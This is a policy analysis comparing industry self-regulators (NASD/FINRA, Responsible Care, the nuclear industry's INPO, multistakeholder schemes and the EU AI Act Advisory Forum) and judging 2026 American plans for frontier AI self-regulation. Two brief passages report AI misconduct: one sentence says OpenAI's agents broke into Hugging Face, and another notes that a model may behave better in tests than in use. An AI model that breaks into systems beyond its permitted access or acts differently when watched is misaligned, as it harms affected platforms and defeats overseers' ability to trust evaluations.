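The SEC counted the formal actions that the NASD brought against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, a group that included the largest firms.

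| Year | Refusing to trade at a quoted price | Faulty trade reporting | Quoting an excessive spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| 1992 | 2 | 6 | 17 |
| 1993 | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| 1994 | 2 | 3 | 65 |
| 1995 | 13 | 16 | 44 |

In 1994, firms that used the automated system filed several thousand complaints that dealers had refused to honour their quotes. An NASD committee threw out most of them under criteria that conflicted with the NASD's own rule. The number of actions in the first two columns rose sharply in 1995, after the SEC opened its inquiry, which suggests the NASD could have brought such cases earlier.

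The last column shows how a count of penalties can mislead. In 1994 the NASD brought 65 actions under a rule that barred dealers from quoting spreads much wider than the narrowest on offer, but the rule did not address a convention that kept even the narrowest spreads wide.

The SEC was slow too. In the 1930s its chairman, William O. Douglas, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. Congress gave the agency much stronger powers over self-regulators in 1975, according to a Cato Institute history of the arrangement. But the SEC began its formal inquiry only in the autumn of 1994, after the economists, journalists and investors' lawyers had made their accusations. Christie and Schultz could do their work because they had data on dealers' quotes, whereas outsiders have no comparable data on the safeguards inside an AI model.

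### What changed when the NASD became FINRA

The NASD accepted a formal censure without admitting or denying the findings. It promised to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement and surveillance instead of paying a fine. It put its regulatory work and Nasdaq into separate subsidiaries and gave people from outside the industry a majority on its main board. Industry committees lost the power to stop staff from bringing a case. Professional hearing officers began chairing disciplinary hearings, although industry members kept the majority on each panel.

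In 2007 the NASD merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm to form FINRA. By then Nasdaq was a separate company, so FINRA no longer had to police a market it owned. Under FINRA's *Special Notice* (2026), dealers and employees of firms that rely on dealing can fill no more than half the seats on a committee that advises on market trading.

FINRA's board has 22 seats, with 10 for the industry, 11 for the public and one for the chief executive. If the chief executive sides with the industry, the vote is tied, so the public members can block a proposal but can't pass one alone. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors. According to FINRA, the board appoints everyone else, including all the public governors, from candidates chosen by its own nominating committee. No investors' organisation has the right to choose a governor.

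Public governors are barred from having a material business relationship with a brokerage firm, but they can have had one in the past. The 11 on the board in August 2026 included a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler and a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley. Four others had held senior posts at financial regulators. Another was the chief lawyer of a pension fund for Texas teachers, which has a stake in what investors pay.

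FINRA's board chair, Scott Curtis, is chief operating officer of the brokerage group Raymond James Financial, and member firms re-elected him to the board in July (FINRA, 2026). One of the newer industry governors, Dan Gallagher, was an SEC commissioner until 2015, later a partner at a law firm, and is now chief legal officer of the trading app Robinhood, according to a FINRA news release. To detect favouritism, an auditor would need to compare what officials decided before such moves with what their colleagues decided in similar cases, because a career like Gallagher's does not show that anyone did a firm a favour.

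Recent changes at FINRA are similarly hard to judge. In April, FINRA (2026) reported that it had moved some lower-risk firms from an examination every four years to one every six, had started telling firms roughly when to expect an examination, and was settling more problems informally. A regulator might make these changes to concentrate on riskier firms or, if captured, to please its members. The best test would be to keep examining a random sample of the lower-risk firms every four years and see whether those examined every six years develop more problems.

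### Responsible Care

Brokerage firms that deal with the public must belong to FINRA, so expulsion can end their business. Chemical companies had much less to fear from their own scheme, Responsible Care. After a leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the industry wanted to win back public trust. The American trade association launched its version of the scheme in 1989, with codes of practice for its members. *Policing Pollution* (Gunningham, 1994) describes the scheme's aims as fewer accidents, less pollution, more credibility and more community involvement in decisions.

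The companies had a common interest in their industry's reputation. *Voluntary Codes*, edited by Kernaghan Webb, quotes Jean Bélanger, the head of the Canadian chemical association, who warned that if a paint company did something wrong, the whole industry would be "tarred by the same brush". Nash finds that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe.

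But a shared reputation also gives each company a reason to leave the work to others. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) identifies three problems. The most polluting firms may be the most eager to join, because they gain most from the scheme's good name. Members may do less than they promised if nobody can check what happens inside their plants. And firms that stay out benefit from the industry's better image without paying for it.

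King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the scheme by comparing members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They used a sample of 1,500 companies and allowed for each plant's size and products. Members reduced their pollution significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King and Lenox conclude that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

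The comparison shows that membership was a poor guide to which companies were improving fastest, although the public was likely to treat it as one. It can't show that membership made any company worse, because companies chose whether to join, and members might have improved even more slowly on their own.

In 2005 the association began requiring members to have outside certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010. To cancel out industry-wide trends, they compared the change in accidents at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other plants. They found no statistically significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a small benefit, but certification clearly did not make a large difference.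 The auditors that AI companies are hiring under the White House accord may have just as little effect if companies face no consequences for a bad report.

The industry's own figures don't show whether membership improves environmental performance. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) counts nearly 1,200 member facilities under third-party audit and reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017. It gives no figure for non-members, which matters because members also improved in the 1990s, but more slowly than their competitors.

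### The nuclear industry's institute

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the strongest case for self-regulation. American utilities founded it in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other utilities spends around two weeks at each plant watching people work, and grades the plant from 1 to 5.

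Joseph Rees explained the institute's success in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Another serious accident at any plant might have led the public to demand the closure of all of them. Federal law also makes every reactor's owner contribute to the damages from a large accident. Each company therefore had a strong reason to care how the worst one operated.

The institute turned this concern into peer pressure. At a yearly meeting, it showed the utilities' chief executives how every plant had scored, so the head of a badly run plant sat among colleagues whose businesses that plant put at risk. Executives could share information fairly freely because most utilities then had a local monopoly and did not compete for customers. Good scores also lowered a company's insurance premiums.

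The institute had, and needed, the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure worked much better once the plant was closed and losing money. The institute had criticised the plant for years, but its owner had not fixed the problems. In 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. The institute then told the company's directors bluntly that their management had failed, and the top executives soon left.

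US nuclear safety improved greatly in the 1980s, with emergency shutdowns falling from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a decade later. But every nuclear utility belonged to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, so nobody could measure the institute's effect by comparing members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for chemicals. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, which must account for some of the improvement.

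The institute's grades are confidential. Rees thought this made plant staff more candid, which is plausible, but it also means that people living near a plant can't tell whether the institute is too lenient and have to trust the commission to notice.

### The defence of self-regulation

Even while condemning the NASD, the SEC defended the principle of self-regulation. It argued that people in an industry know its complexities and can respond quickly to problems, that their work adds to the government's resources, and that a private body can demand higher ethical standards than the law does. In May, the chairman of the federal agency that regulates derivatives told FINRA's annual conference that modern markets are too complex and fast-moving for government agencies to oversee alone (FINRA, 2026).

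The argument from expertise is the most convincing. An experienced reactor operator may spot a bad habit that an inspector with a checklist would miss, and an engineer who has trained a frontier model may know which test results to distrust. But the NASD's experts understood the pricing convention and did not want to end it. Expertise is most useful when the experts can't profit from the fault they find, so a body could borrow industry staff for inspections but keep them out of decisions about penalties.

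A private body can write a rule quickly, but a public agency then has to check that the rule doesn't simply protect those who wrote it. The SEC generally has up to 240 days to decide on a FINRA proposal, and an AI developer might release several models in that time. Skipping the check would save time but make capture easier. One compromise is to let stricter safety rules take effect immediately and make weaker ones wait for approval, though the agency would have to watch for strict rules designed to keep out a competitor.

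Funding is the weakest of the three arguments. A self-regulatory body saves taxpayers money, but a compulsory levy does the same without giving the industry any seats.

### Whether frontier developers meet the conditions

Frontier developers are only partly exposed to each other's failures. A catastrophe caused by one company's model would probably bring strict rules for all of them, and each would suffer if the public turned against AI. But a smaller failure may help competitors, because customers who lose confidence in one developer can quickly move to another. The federal restrictions of June 2026 also applied to particular companies. And a foreign developer that publishes its models could damage the reputation of American companies without belonging to their self-regulatory body.

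Some of the conditions for peer pressure exist in frontier AI, since there are few leading developers and their executives know one another. But INPO's method relies on sending one company's staff into another's plant for two weeks. An AI developer is very unlikely to let a competitor's engineers study its unreleased model, and competition law might limit what they could discuss. Retired staff or independent testers could do the inspections, but chief executives would care less about their disapproval than about that of other chief executives.

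Peer pressure can also support a bad practice. Nasdaq dealers used it to punish colleagues who offered investors better prices. If AI executives came to believe that long safety tests would make them fall behind competitors, they might treat a cautious company as a nuisance.

The United States has no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI developers. Federal testing is voluntary, and the state laws in California and New York impose penalties that a company with billions in revenue could easily afford. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, but it did so through export controls. A self-regulatory body can't warn its members that a bad grade will lead to closure if nobody knows what the government's standard is. The European Commission comes closer to being such a regulator, because it can keep a model off the European market.

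Safety is also harder to measure in AI than in nuclear power. Nuclear operators could count emergency shutdowns and compare plants from year to year. AI developers have no agreed measure of that kind, and a model may behave better in a test than in use.

Frontier AI therefore mostly lacks the conditions that made the nuclear institute work. A law could supply the regulator by letting an agency suspend a model under published criteria. It could also create more of a shared fate by making all developers contribute to a fund for victims of large AI-assisted attacks, which would give them a financial reason to worry about the least careful developers. Without such a law, an industry body would probably look more like Responsible Care than the nuclear institute.

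### A short capture audit

Someone with no access to a self-regulatory body's private discussions can still learn a good deal about it by asking four questions. The last column gives the answers they would have found for the NASD at the end of 1994.

| Question | Evidence to collect | The NASD in 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Each firm's share of income, and any business the body runs itself | It owned the market it policed and feared losing companies to the New York exchange |
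| Who appoints? | Who chose each board and committee member, and where that person worked before | Member firms had a guaranteed majority on the board, and their people decided which cases went ahead |
| Whose proposals pass? | The origin and fate of every proposal that somebody opposed | Dealers often originated limits on a trading system they disliked |
| How often are members sanctioned? | Complaints, penalties and repeat offences, by rule and by size of firm | Several thousand complaints about broken quotes, and two formal actions against the group that included the largest firms |

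The third question should cover only contested proposals, because unanimous votes on routine matters would hide the pattern. Even if developers won 16 of 20 contested votes, the auditor would still need to read the losing proposals, since some may have deserved to lose. The auditor should also ask which proposals never reached a vote.

Penalty counts need the most careful interpretation because they may leave out problems that firms fix informally. FINRA says, for example, that three new surveillance checks led firms to fix the problems behind 602 alerts in 2025. An auditor should record how many faults the body found, how many the firms fixed and how long the fixes took. A sudden rise in penalties just after an outside investigation begins is a bad sign, as it was in 1995.

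The body shouldn't choose its own auditor. The audit should happen at least once a year, and the underlying figures should be public. For frontier AI, the example council's testers could do the audit, provided they don't plan to join a developer.

INPO would do badly on this audit because the industry funds and governs it, and outsiders can't see its grades. The four questions measure how easily an industry could capture a body, so the auditor also needs to test the body's work directly. With a developer's help, a public agency could occasionally send the self-regulatory body a model with a deliberately broken safeguard, without telling anyone there, and see whether its examiners report the fault.

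## How affected groups lose influence after they are seated

Anyone can see from its membership list that the nuclear industry's institute has no seats for people who live near a plant. It is much harder to notice when a body gives affected groups seats but little influence. The best evidence on this problem comes from multistakeholder initiatives, voluntary schemes in which companies and campaigners have jointly set standards for goods such as coffee, timber and clothing since the 1990s.

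### Forty schemes that companies and campaigners share

MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) examines 40 multi-stakeholder initiatives, including the Forest Stewardship Council, which together had over 10,000 member companies. MSI Integrity, which grew out of a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, spent a decade interviewing hundreds of people and reading more than 1,500 pages of the initiatives' rules. Only one of the 40 initiatives, the Global Network Initiative, dealt specifically with technology.

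Nearly all the governing bodies included both industry and civil society. Only five, or 13 per cent, included people from the affected populations, such as farm workers or residents near a mine, and they were not a majority on any board. The initiatives relied on campaign organisations to speak for affected people. MSI Integrity found that these organisations lacked the resources to do so, and that their presence did not guarantee that anyone represented the people most affected.

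An earlier survey, the Kenan Institute for Ethics' *The New Regulators MSI Database Report* (2018), found that one group outnumbered every other by at least two to one on the main decision-making body in 40 per cent of initiatives. That group could be civil society, so the figure does not measure industry control. One initiative in five could not punish members that broke its standards.

MSI Integrity concluded that the initiatives had failed to protect people from abuse by companies. It reports, for example, that some workers earned as little as 14 cents a day producing tea that two well-known schemes had certified. It thought the initiatives were useful for learning, building trust and trying out ideas, and could get results when the companies wanted to change. If the companies lost interest, the other members could do little about it.

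ISEAL, an association of sustainability standards bodies, welcomed the research but thought it should have distinguished more between initiatives. Its *Response to MSI Integrity report* points to a collection of more than 700 studies and says the evidence shows that standards can prevent the worst practices, make small farms more profitable and preserve tree cover. ISEAL also accepts that standards alone can do only a limited amount for human rights.

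Both could be right, because a scheme can protect trees, which outsiders can count, and still fail a worker who is afraid to complain. MSI Integrity's evidence is also stronger on how the initiatives work than on what they achieve. In the previous five years, only five of the 20 oldest had directly measured their effects on the people concerned. So there is very little proof that the schemes succeed, but nobody knows how those people would have fared without them.

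### Negotiating American regulations by consensus

Companies can leave a voluntary scheme, which gives them an advantage over campaigners. Negotiated rulemaking in the United States removes much of that advantage, because the federal agency running the talks can regulate the companies whether or not they agree. The agency forms a committee of regulated firms, trade associations, citizen groups and its own staff, which meets in public to draft a rule. Everyone must agree to the draft, unless the members unanimously accept a looser definition of consensus. The agency then usually proposes the committee's text and invites public comments, as it would for any other rule.

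Supporters expected negotiated rulemaking to save time and prevent lawsuits, since likely opponents would already have settled their differences. In *Assessing Consensus*, Coglianese (1997) tested both claims across all federal agencies over 13 years and found that it had not proved better than the ordinary process. Six of the Environmental Protection Agency's 12 negotiated rules ended up in court, which Coglianese says was a higher rate than for the agency's rules overall.

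Twelve rules are too few for a firm conclusion. If people normally challenged a quarter of the agency's rules, for example, six or more of a random 12 would be challenged about 5 per cent of the time. Agencies also don't pick rules for negotiation at random, and if they picked the most contentious ones, the comparison would make negotiation look worse than it is.

Philip Harter, a lawyer who had promoted the method since 1982, objected to how Coglianese measured the length of the process and argued that he had overlooked differences between the lawsuits. Coglianese stood by his findings. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* describes bipartisan support for the method as a way to involve affected parties early, but notes the doubts about speed and litigation.

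Kerwin and Langbein (1995) studied eight negotiations over rules at the Environmental Protection Agency, seven of which ended successfully. Their later work found that negotiators were more satisfied than people who had commented on ordinary rules. But satisfaction scores don't show whether a citizen group was satisfied because it won better protection or because everyone treated it politely.

This research was mostly about speed, lawsuits and satisfaction, so it offers little direct evidence of who gained influence. It does show that a veto has limits, because a citizen group on the committee can't be outvoted but has to go through both the negotiation and the ordinary comment period that follows. Coglianese argues that negotiation can also create new disputes, such as over who should have been on the committee or whether the final rule matches the deal.

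An agreement may also never be carried out. In the late 1970s, environmental groups and companies in the National Coal Policy Project agreed on several hundred proposals, most of which were never enacted. Both sides had spent time and made concessions, but the companies lost less because they could keep operating under the existing rules.

### Outvoted, worn out, consulted late or used for show

Campaigners who want a stronger standard usually need some companies to vote for it, and the Forest Stewardship Council's 2022 motion on tracing wood failed because too few companies did.

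A group with enough votes can still lose influence if its staff run out of time. The example council's grants pay for one full-time specialist in each affected group. Suppose the developer proposes five working groups on its safeguards, and each needs a three-hour meeting and five hours of reading a week. Covering all five would take the hospitals' specialist 40 hours a week, leaving no time to ask hospitals what they need. The developer could send a different employee to each working group. MSI Integrity found that members who opposed a change could also use delays to use up campaigners' limited resources. The council should therefore let groups contribute in writing, and no working group should settle anything before the delegates vote.

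Consulting a group late also weakens it. If the developer has already announced a launch date and signed contracts with its first customers, the hospitals can still ask for a delay, but a delay would mean breaking those contracts. Other delegates may count that against a delay even though the developer created the problem. The statute could require the council to ignore commitments the developer made before the review.

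Finally, a group's presence can make a weak arrangement look adequate. Over three quarters of the 40 initiatives used words like "fair", "sustainable" or "responsible" in their name or mission, and few shoppers would read a technical standard to check these claims. Governments relied on the initiatives too, and at least 16 of 23 national plans on business and human rights referred to them.

Some campaigners have left weak schemes after realising that their own reputation was making those schemes look credible. But MSI Integrity observes that their departure has let companies dominate the field even more. A hospital association that was losing every vote on the example council would also have to choose between leaving and lending credibility to decisions it opposed. It would be better able to stay if the council published each delegate's vote with every decision, because the developer would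 then find it harder to claim that the hospitals had supported an approval they voted against.

### Who sits on the EU's Advisory Forum

The EU AI Act created an Advisory Forum to advise the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states. According to the European Commission's *Article 67*, the forum's membership must balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, among commercial members, smaller and larger companies. The Commission appoints the members and says it chose 174 from more than 700 applications to serve two-year terms. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity and three European standards organisations are permanent members.

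*Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), reports that 36 of the Forum's 174 members, or 21 per cent, come from organisations registered as non-profits. ECNL says that only a fifth of the seats go to groups focused on rights and the public interest. It has a staff member on the Forum and has campaigned for a stronger civil society role. Industry members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and large trade associations, according to Lupa.cz's *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu*.

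ECNL's figure doesn't prove that the Commission broke the balance rule. Academics could reasonably count as non-commercial, which would raise the share above a fifth. But many trade associations are legally non-profits, so an organisation's registration doesn't always show whose interests it represents. A proper test would classify all 174 members by whose interests they represent and who funds them.

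For illustration, suppose that all 174 appointed members vote and the permanent members do not.

| Share needed to adopt an opinion | Votes needed to adopt | Votes needed to block | Could the 36 non-profits block it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 88 | 87 | No |
| Two thirds | 116 | 59 | No |
| Three quarters | 131 | 44 | No |
| Four fifths | 140 | 35 | Yes, if they voted together |

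Even under the four-fifths rule, the non-profits could only just block an opinion. If the five permanent members also voted for it, blocking it would take 36 votes, so it would pass if a single non-profit were absent. The non-profits may also disagree with one another, since a consumer group and a disability group can want different things from the same rule.

The Forum adopted its rules of procedure on 16 November 2026. The European Commission's announcement, *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, does not give the voting threshold. The Commission's standard rules for expert groups use a simple majority and let dissenting members attach their reasons to an opinion. If the Forum copied those rules, the 36 non-profits would need 51 allies to block an opinion.

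Blocking an opinion would achieve fairly little, because the Forum only advises and the Commission can go ahead without one. A minority on such a body gains more from the right to publish a dissent than from the power to block its advice.

The non-profits did better when members chose leaders. At the same meeting, members elected one co-chair for commercial interests and one for non-commercial interests, each for two years. The non-commercial co-chair is Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group. The commercial co-chair comes from Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, so neither co-chair works for a frontier developer.

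### Who decides what the Forum discusses

Article 67 allows the Forum to prepare opinions "at the request of the Board or the Commission", but does not expressly allow it to offer unrequested ones. The AI Act does let the Scientific Panel, a separate group of 60 independent experts, alert the AI Office on its own initiative if it suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the EU. The Forum would have no equivalent power if its members thought that a hacking model was about to endanger hospitals.

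The Forum does not appear to have issued an opinion in its first five months. In November, the AI Office was still presenting topics on which it might want advice. Members discussed either AI companions or AI agents in smaller groups, then reported their main conclusions to the full meeting.

Smaller groups are hard to avoid in a body this size, since one round of two-minute comments from every appointed member would take nearly six hours. But the split also affects who gets heard. Suppose the Forum set up ten subgroups and each non-profit had time for only one. Each subgroup would have fewer than four non-profits on average, while a large company with more staff to support its member could prepare for several subgroups. ECTP, a construction research network that circulated the call for applications, notes that members are not paid.

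Distance from Brussels can also reduce a group's influence, although the Forum has made this less of a problem. According to the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA, 2026), the Forum held its first meeting online and let members join the second remotely, so groups based elsewhere can attend without paying for travel. They may still find it harder to pick up the informal knowledge that helps people influence a draft before a meeting.

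### Decisions made before the Forum was ready

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 September 2025 | Applications to join the Forum close |
| 19 May 2026 | The Commission publishes draft guidelines on which AI systems are high-risk |
| 1 June 2026 | The Commission announces that it has appointed the Forum |
| 19 June 2026 | The Forum meets for the first time |
| 23 July 2026 | Public comments on the draft guidelines close |
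| 27 July 2026 | Amendments to the AI Act take effect |
| 16 November 2026 | The Forum adopts its rules and elects its co-chairs |

The call for applications was open for about two months, according to CADE's *European Commission ppens applications for AI Act Advisory Forum* (2025). Almost nine months then passed before the Commission announced the members. In April 2026, 30 organisations and several individuals complained to the head of the AI Office. In Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, they argued that many discussions about the law were mainly between the AI Office and the member states, and that contributing required connections in Brussels. They added that small organisations with uncertain funding need a timetable to plan their staffing.

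The delay left the Forum without a settled way to reach a joint view on the draft guidelines. According to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*, the Commission first set a deadline of 23 June for comments, four days after the Forum's first meeting, and later extended it by a month. When the extended deadline passed, the Forum still had no co-chairs or rules, though its members could comment individually like anyone else.

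The amendments to the Act were more important. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains that they postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Legislators had largely settled the matter before the Forum could have given them formal advice, so the non-profits lost an official opportunity to oppose the postponement. The Forum's advice might not have changed the result, and its many industry members might well have supported the delay.

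The Commission had hundreds of applications to assess, and it consulted civil society in other ways, which was welcomed in the letter, so the delay does not prove that it meant to exclude anyone. Still, while the Forum's applicants were waiting, the European Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI* invited senior participants, particularly AI developers, investors and industrial companies, to join a different group, with a deadline of 12 March. That group's subject was European competitiveness, sovereignty and security, so it did not replace the Advisory Forum. But the call suggests that the AI Office could organise a meeting of experts when it considered one urgent.

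### Separate meetings for developers on the Code of Practice

The general-purpose AI Code of Practice has had more practical effect on frontier developers than the Forum. Developers can follow it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. The AI Office began the drafting process in 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society. Independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote successive drafts, on which all participants could comment.

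Model developers could also attend dedicated workshops with the chairs. The AI Office said this was because the code was mainly addressed to them, and it promised to share minutes with the other participants. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that the workshops gave the largest companies privileged access.

Minutes only partly make up for being left out of a small meeting. In the meeting, a developer can explain why a proposed test is impractical, hear the chair's doubts and offer alternative wording. Someone who reads the minutes later can object, but can't take part in the discussion. An absent hospital security manager, for example, might have known that the alternative wording ignored older medical equipment.

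The text moved away from what some civil society groups wanted. Under early drafts, every signatory had to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but the third draft moved this to a list of risks companies could consider. The change came after the workshops began, but this doesn't prove that the workshops caused it. The companies didn't get everything they wanted either. Meta refused to sign the final code in July 2025, saying it went further than the Act.

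The difference in access has continued since the code was finished. The AI Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce, made up of the companies that signed the code, which discusses how to apply it. According to the European Commission, the taskforce's fourth meeting covered the chapters on safety and security and on copyright. Those chapters matter to potential victims of cyberattacks and to writers and artists, but neither group has members on the taskforce.

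The taskforce is useful because companies that have to carry out a code need somewhere to ask what it means, and they may describe their difficulties more frankly without their critics present. But interpretation can change how demanding a rule is. If the code requires a "rigorous" test, for instance, a discussion of what counts as rigorous may matter more than the original wording. The AI Office could withhold confidential details and still ask the Forum to comment on each proposed interpretation before adopting it.

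### Who writes the technical standards

Technical standards can have a stronger legal effect than either the Forum's advice or the code. JTC 21, a joint AI committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, drafts standards to support the AI Act. In late 2026 the Commission published the reference to the first one, which covers how a provider of high-risk AI manages quality. A provider that follows it is presumed to meet the matching part of the Act, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains. This presumption makes it harder to argue that the provider has broken that part of the law.

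In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of JTC 21. About 55 per cent came from companies or consultancies and about 9 per cent from civil society, less than half the non-profits' share of the Advisory Forum. Corporate Europe Observatory opposes corporate lobbying, and not all consultants work for AI developers, but the gap is too large for a few doubtful classifications to explain.

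Seats are also a poor guide to influence on JTC 21, because national standards bodies cast the formal votes. European organisations that represent consumers, workers and the environment can take part and comment, but they can't vote. A consumer group that wants to change a vote has to persuade national bodies, which may mean joining committees in several countries. The experts who regularly turn up to draft the standards settle much of the wording before the vote. Companies can treat drafting as part of an engineer's job, while most charities would have to raise money for it.

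In October 2025, with the drafts far behind schedule, CEN and CENELEC agreed that a small group of experts could complete the most delayed ones, and that a standard could go without a final vote if it had passed an earlier one. The hurry was understandable because companies and regulators needed the standards, but a small charity that had saved its limited time for the final vote could lose its last chance to influence the text.

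The standards committee mainly supports the rules on high-risk systems, so it has much less to do with the release of frontier models than the Code of Practice does. It is more relevant as a warning to the example council. If the council's statute required "adequate" safeguards and left a technical committee to define them, that committee could decide most of what the hospitals expected to negotiate.

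### The case for giving industry a large role

The Commission presents the Forum as a source of independent technical expertise. *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026) says that the Commission sought a balance of gender, geography and expertise, including knowledge of the sectors the Act covers. On this view, a member from a hospital supplier or a car company is there mainly to explain how a rule would work in that industry. A body with equal numbers from industry and civil society might be more politically balanced but have less of this knowledge.

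Industry members make a similar argument. Lukáš Benzl, who heads the Czech AI association, said in a LinkedIn post reported by Lupa.cz that he would represent the association's members and the wider Czech AI sector. He wants the rules to support innovation and competitiveness as well as safety and trust, and he wants to bring in the experience of companies, schools and public administration. Small firms like many of those he speaks for have little in common with OpenAI or Google, so treating the whole commercial side as one bloc would be a mistake.

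These are good reasons to consult industry widely, but weaker reasons to give it most of the influence. An engineer can explain how long a safety test takes without having a vote on whether the law should require it. Expertise is also a reason to give seats to affected groups, such as hospitals.

The Forum could improve its position without a change to the Act. Article 67 lets it invite outside experts and requires it to publish a yearly report on its activities. The co-chairs could use that report to list every request for advice, how long members had to respond, which members disagreed and what the Commission did with the advice. They could also list the important decisions on which nobody consulted the Forum.

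## Judging the American plans for AI industry self-regulation

None of the main American plans of 2026 guarantees a seat to hospitals, workers or consumers, whereas the EU's Advisory Forum has at least some members who speak for people outside the industry. The federal plans followed the government's improvised restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in June. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and public concern then grew.

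In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes a similar body in much more detail. The White House accord of September relies on the companies themselves, and two new California laws rely on private auditors.

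| Plan | Who sits | Who pays | What it can stop | Who can challenge it | Place for affected groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | A board that includes technical experts and open-source representatives | Mostly industry | Nothing at first, later the US release of a frontier model that fails its tests | Not stated | Open-source representatives only |
| Thomas's design | Governors elected by developers, and slightly more independent ones | Companies that supply computing power | Use of a model that fails its tests | Developers, through the board, an agency and the courts | No reserved seats |
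| White House accord | Each company's own staff, auditor and directors | Each company | Nothing | Nobody | None |
| California's auditor laws | Private auditors on a state register | The company that orders the audit | Nothing | The state can investigate auditors | Advisory working groups |

### A FINRA for AI

Hassabis would start with a voluntary scheme. Developers whose models exceeded certain benchmark thresholds would share those models with the standards body up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body might also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

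He doesn't say who would decide whether the tests had proved effective. If the board decided, developers with enough allies on it could keep the scheme voluntary by finding fault with the tests. A statute could prevent this by setting a date on which testing becomes compulsory unless a public agency postpones it.

At first the body would consult developers when designing its tests, which would make it easier for developers to train a model to pass. Hassabis wants the body eventually to write its own secret tests. That takes expensive staff and a great deal of computing power, so he expects most of the money to come from industry.

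Even excellent tests would not show the example council how long hospitals need for repairs. Hassabis accepts that questions about values and the economy shouldn't be left to technologists alone, but he separates them from the technical work, and releasing a hacking model raises both kinds of question at once. His "open-source representatives" might be volunteer maintainers or companies that publish their models, and those groups would probably disagree about an early release.

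The administration seemed interested. In July, Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis had received "very positive" signals from officials and hoped to have the body running before the end of the year. Days later, according to Thomas, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator, modelled on FINRA, that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing it. Thomas thinks the SEC knows how to supervise such a body but lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge dangerous models. He would instead build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

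*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the idea was gaining support by late July. But according to *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (Axios, 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted something closer to the Federal Aviation Administration, a government agency that could block releases from the day it opened. His version would make the most difference early on, when Hassabis's body could only ask for cooperation.

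### How well the Lawfare design guards against capture

Thomas, writing for the legal site Lawfare, expects critics to say that a self-regulatory body will either serve the industry or stifle it, and he tries to guard against both. His first safeguard is a board on which independent governors outnumber industry governors by two or three. A margin of three is better. If developers elect five governors and there are seven independents, a rule needs seven of the 12 votes. The developers would need to persuade only two independents, while the independents could pass a rule alone only if all seven agreed. With an eighth independent, they could lose one vote and still win, because a majority of 13 is also seven.

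The appointment rule is riskier. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose each new independent governor, who would then need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents. Thomas wants people whom the industry respects. But three of the five industry governors could block anyone they expected to be tough, and after a few rejections the committee would probably start proposing milder candidates. The rule could instead let developers object publicly to a candidate but not block one.

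Governors can also be independent without representing stakeholders. Thomas cites FINRA's test of independence, which is based on business ties. The head of a hospital chain that buys AI from Google might fail a test like that, while a retired economist who knew nothing about hospitals would pass. Civil society might help to choose the first independent governors, but after that the board would largely choose its own members.

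The money would come from a charge on companies that supply computing power, with upper and lower limits set in the statute. Thomas expects this to dilute the influence of any single developer. The lower limit would protect well against a hostile budget cut. His claim about dilution is less convincing, because Google is both a major supplier and a frontier developer, Amazon has a large investment in Anthropic, and Microsoft has one in OpenAI.

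Thomas suggests about $1 million a year as a benchmark for a good AI engineer. At that rate, the example council's eight technical staff would cost $8 million instead of $3 million, and its total budget would rise from $10 million to $15 million.

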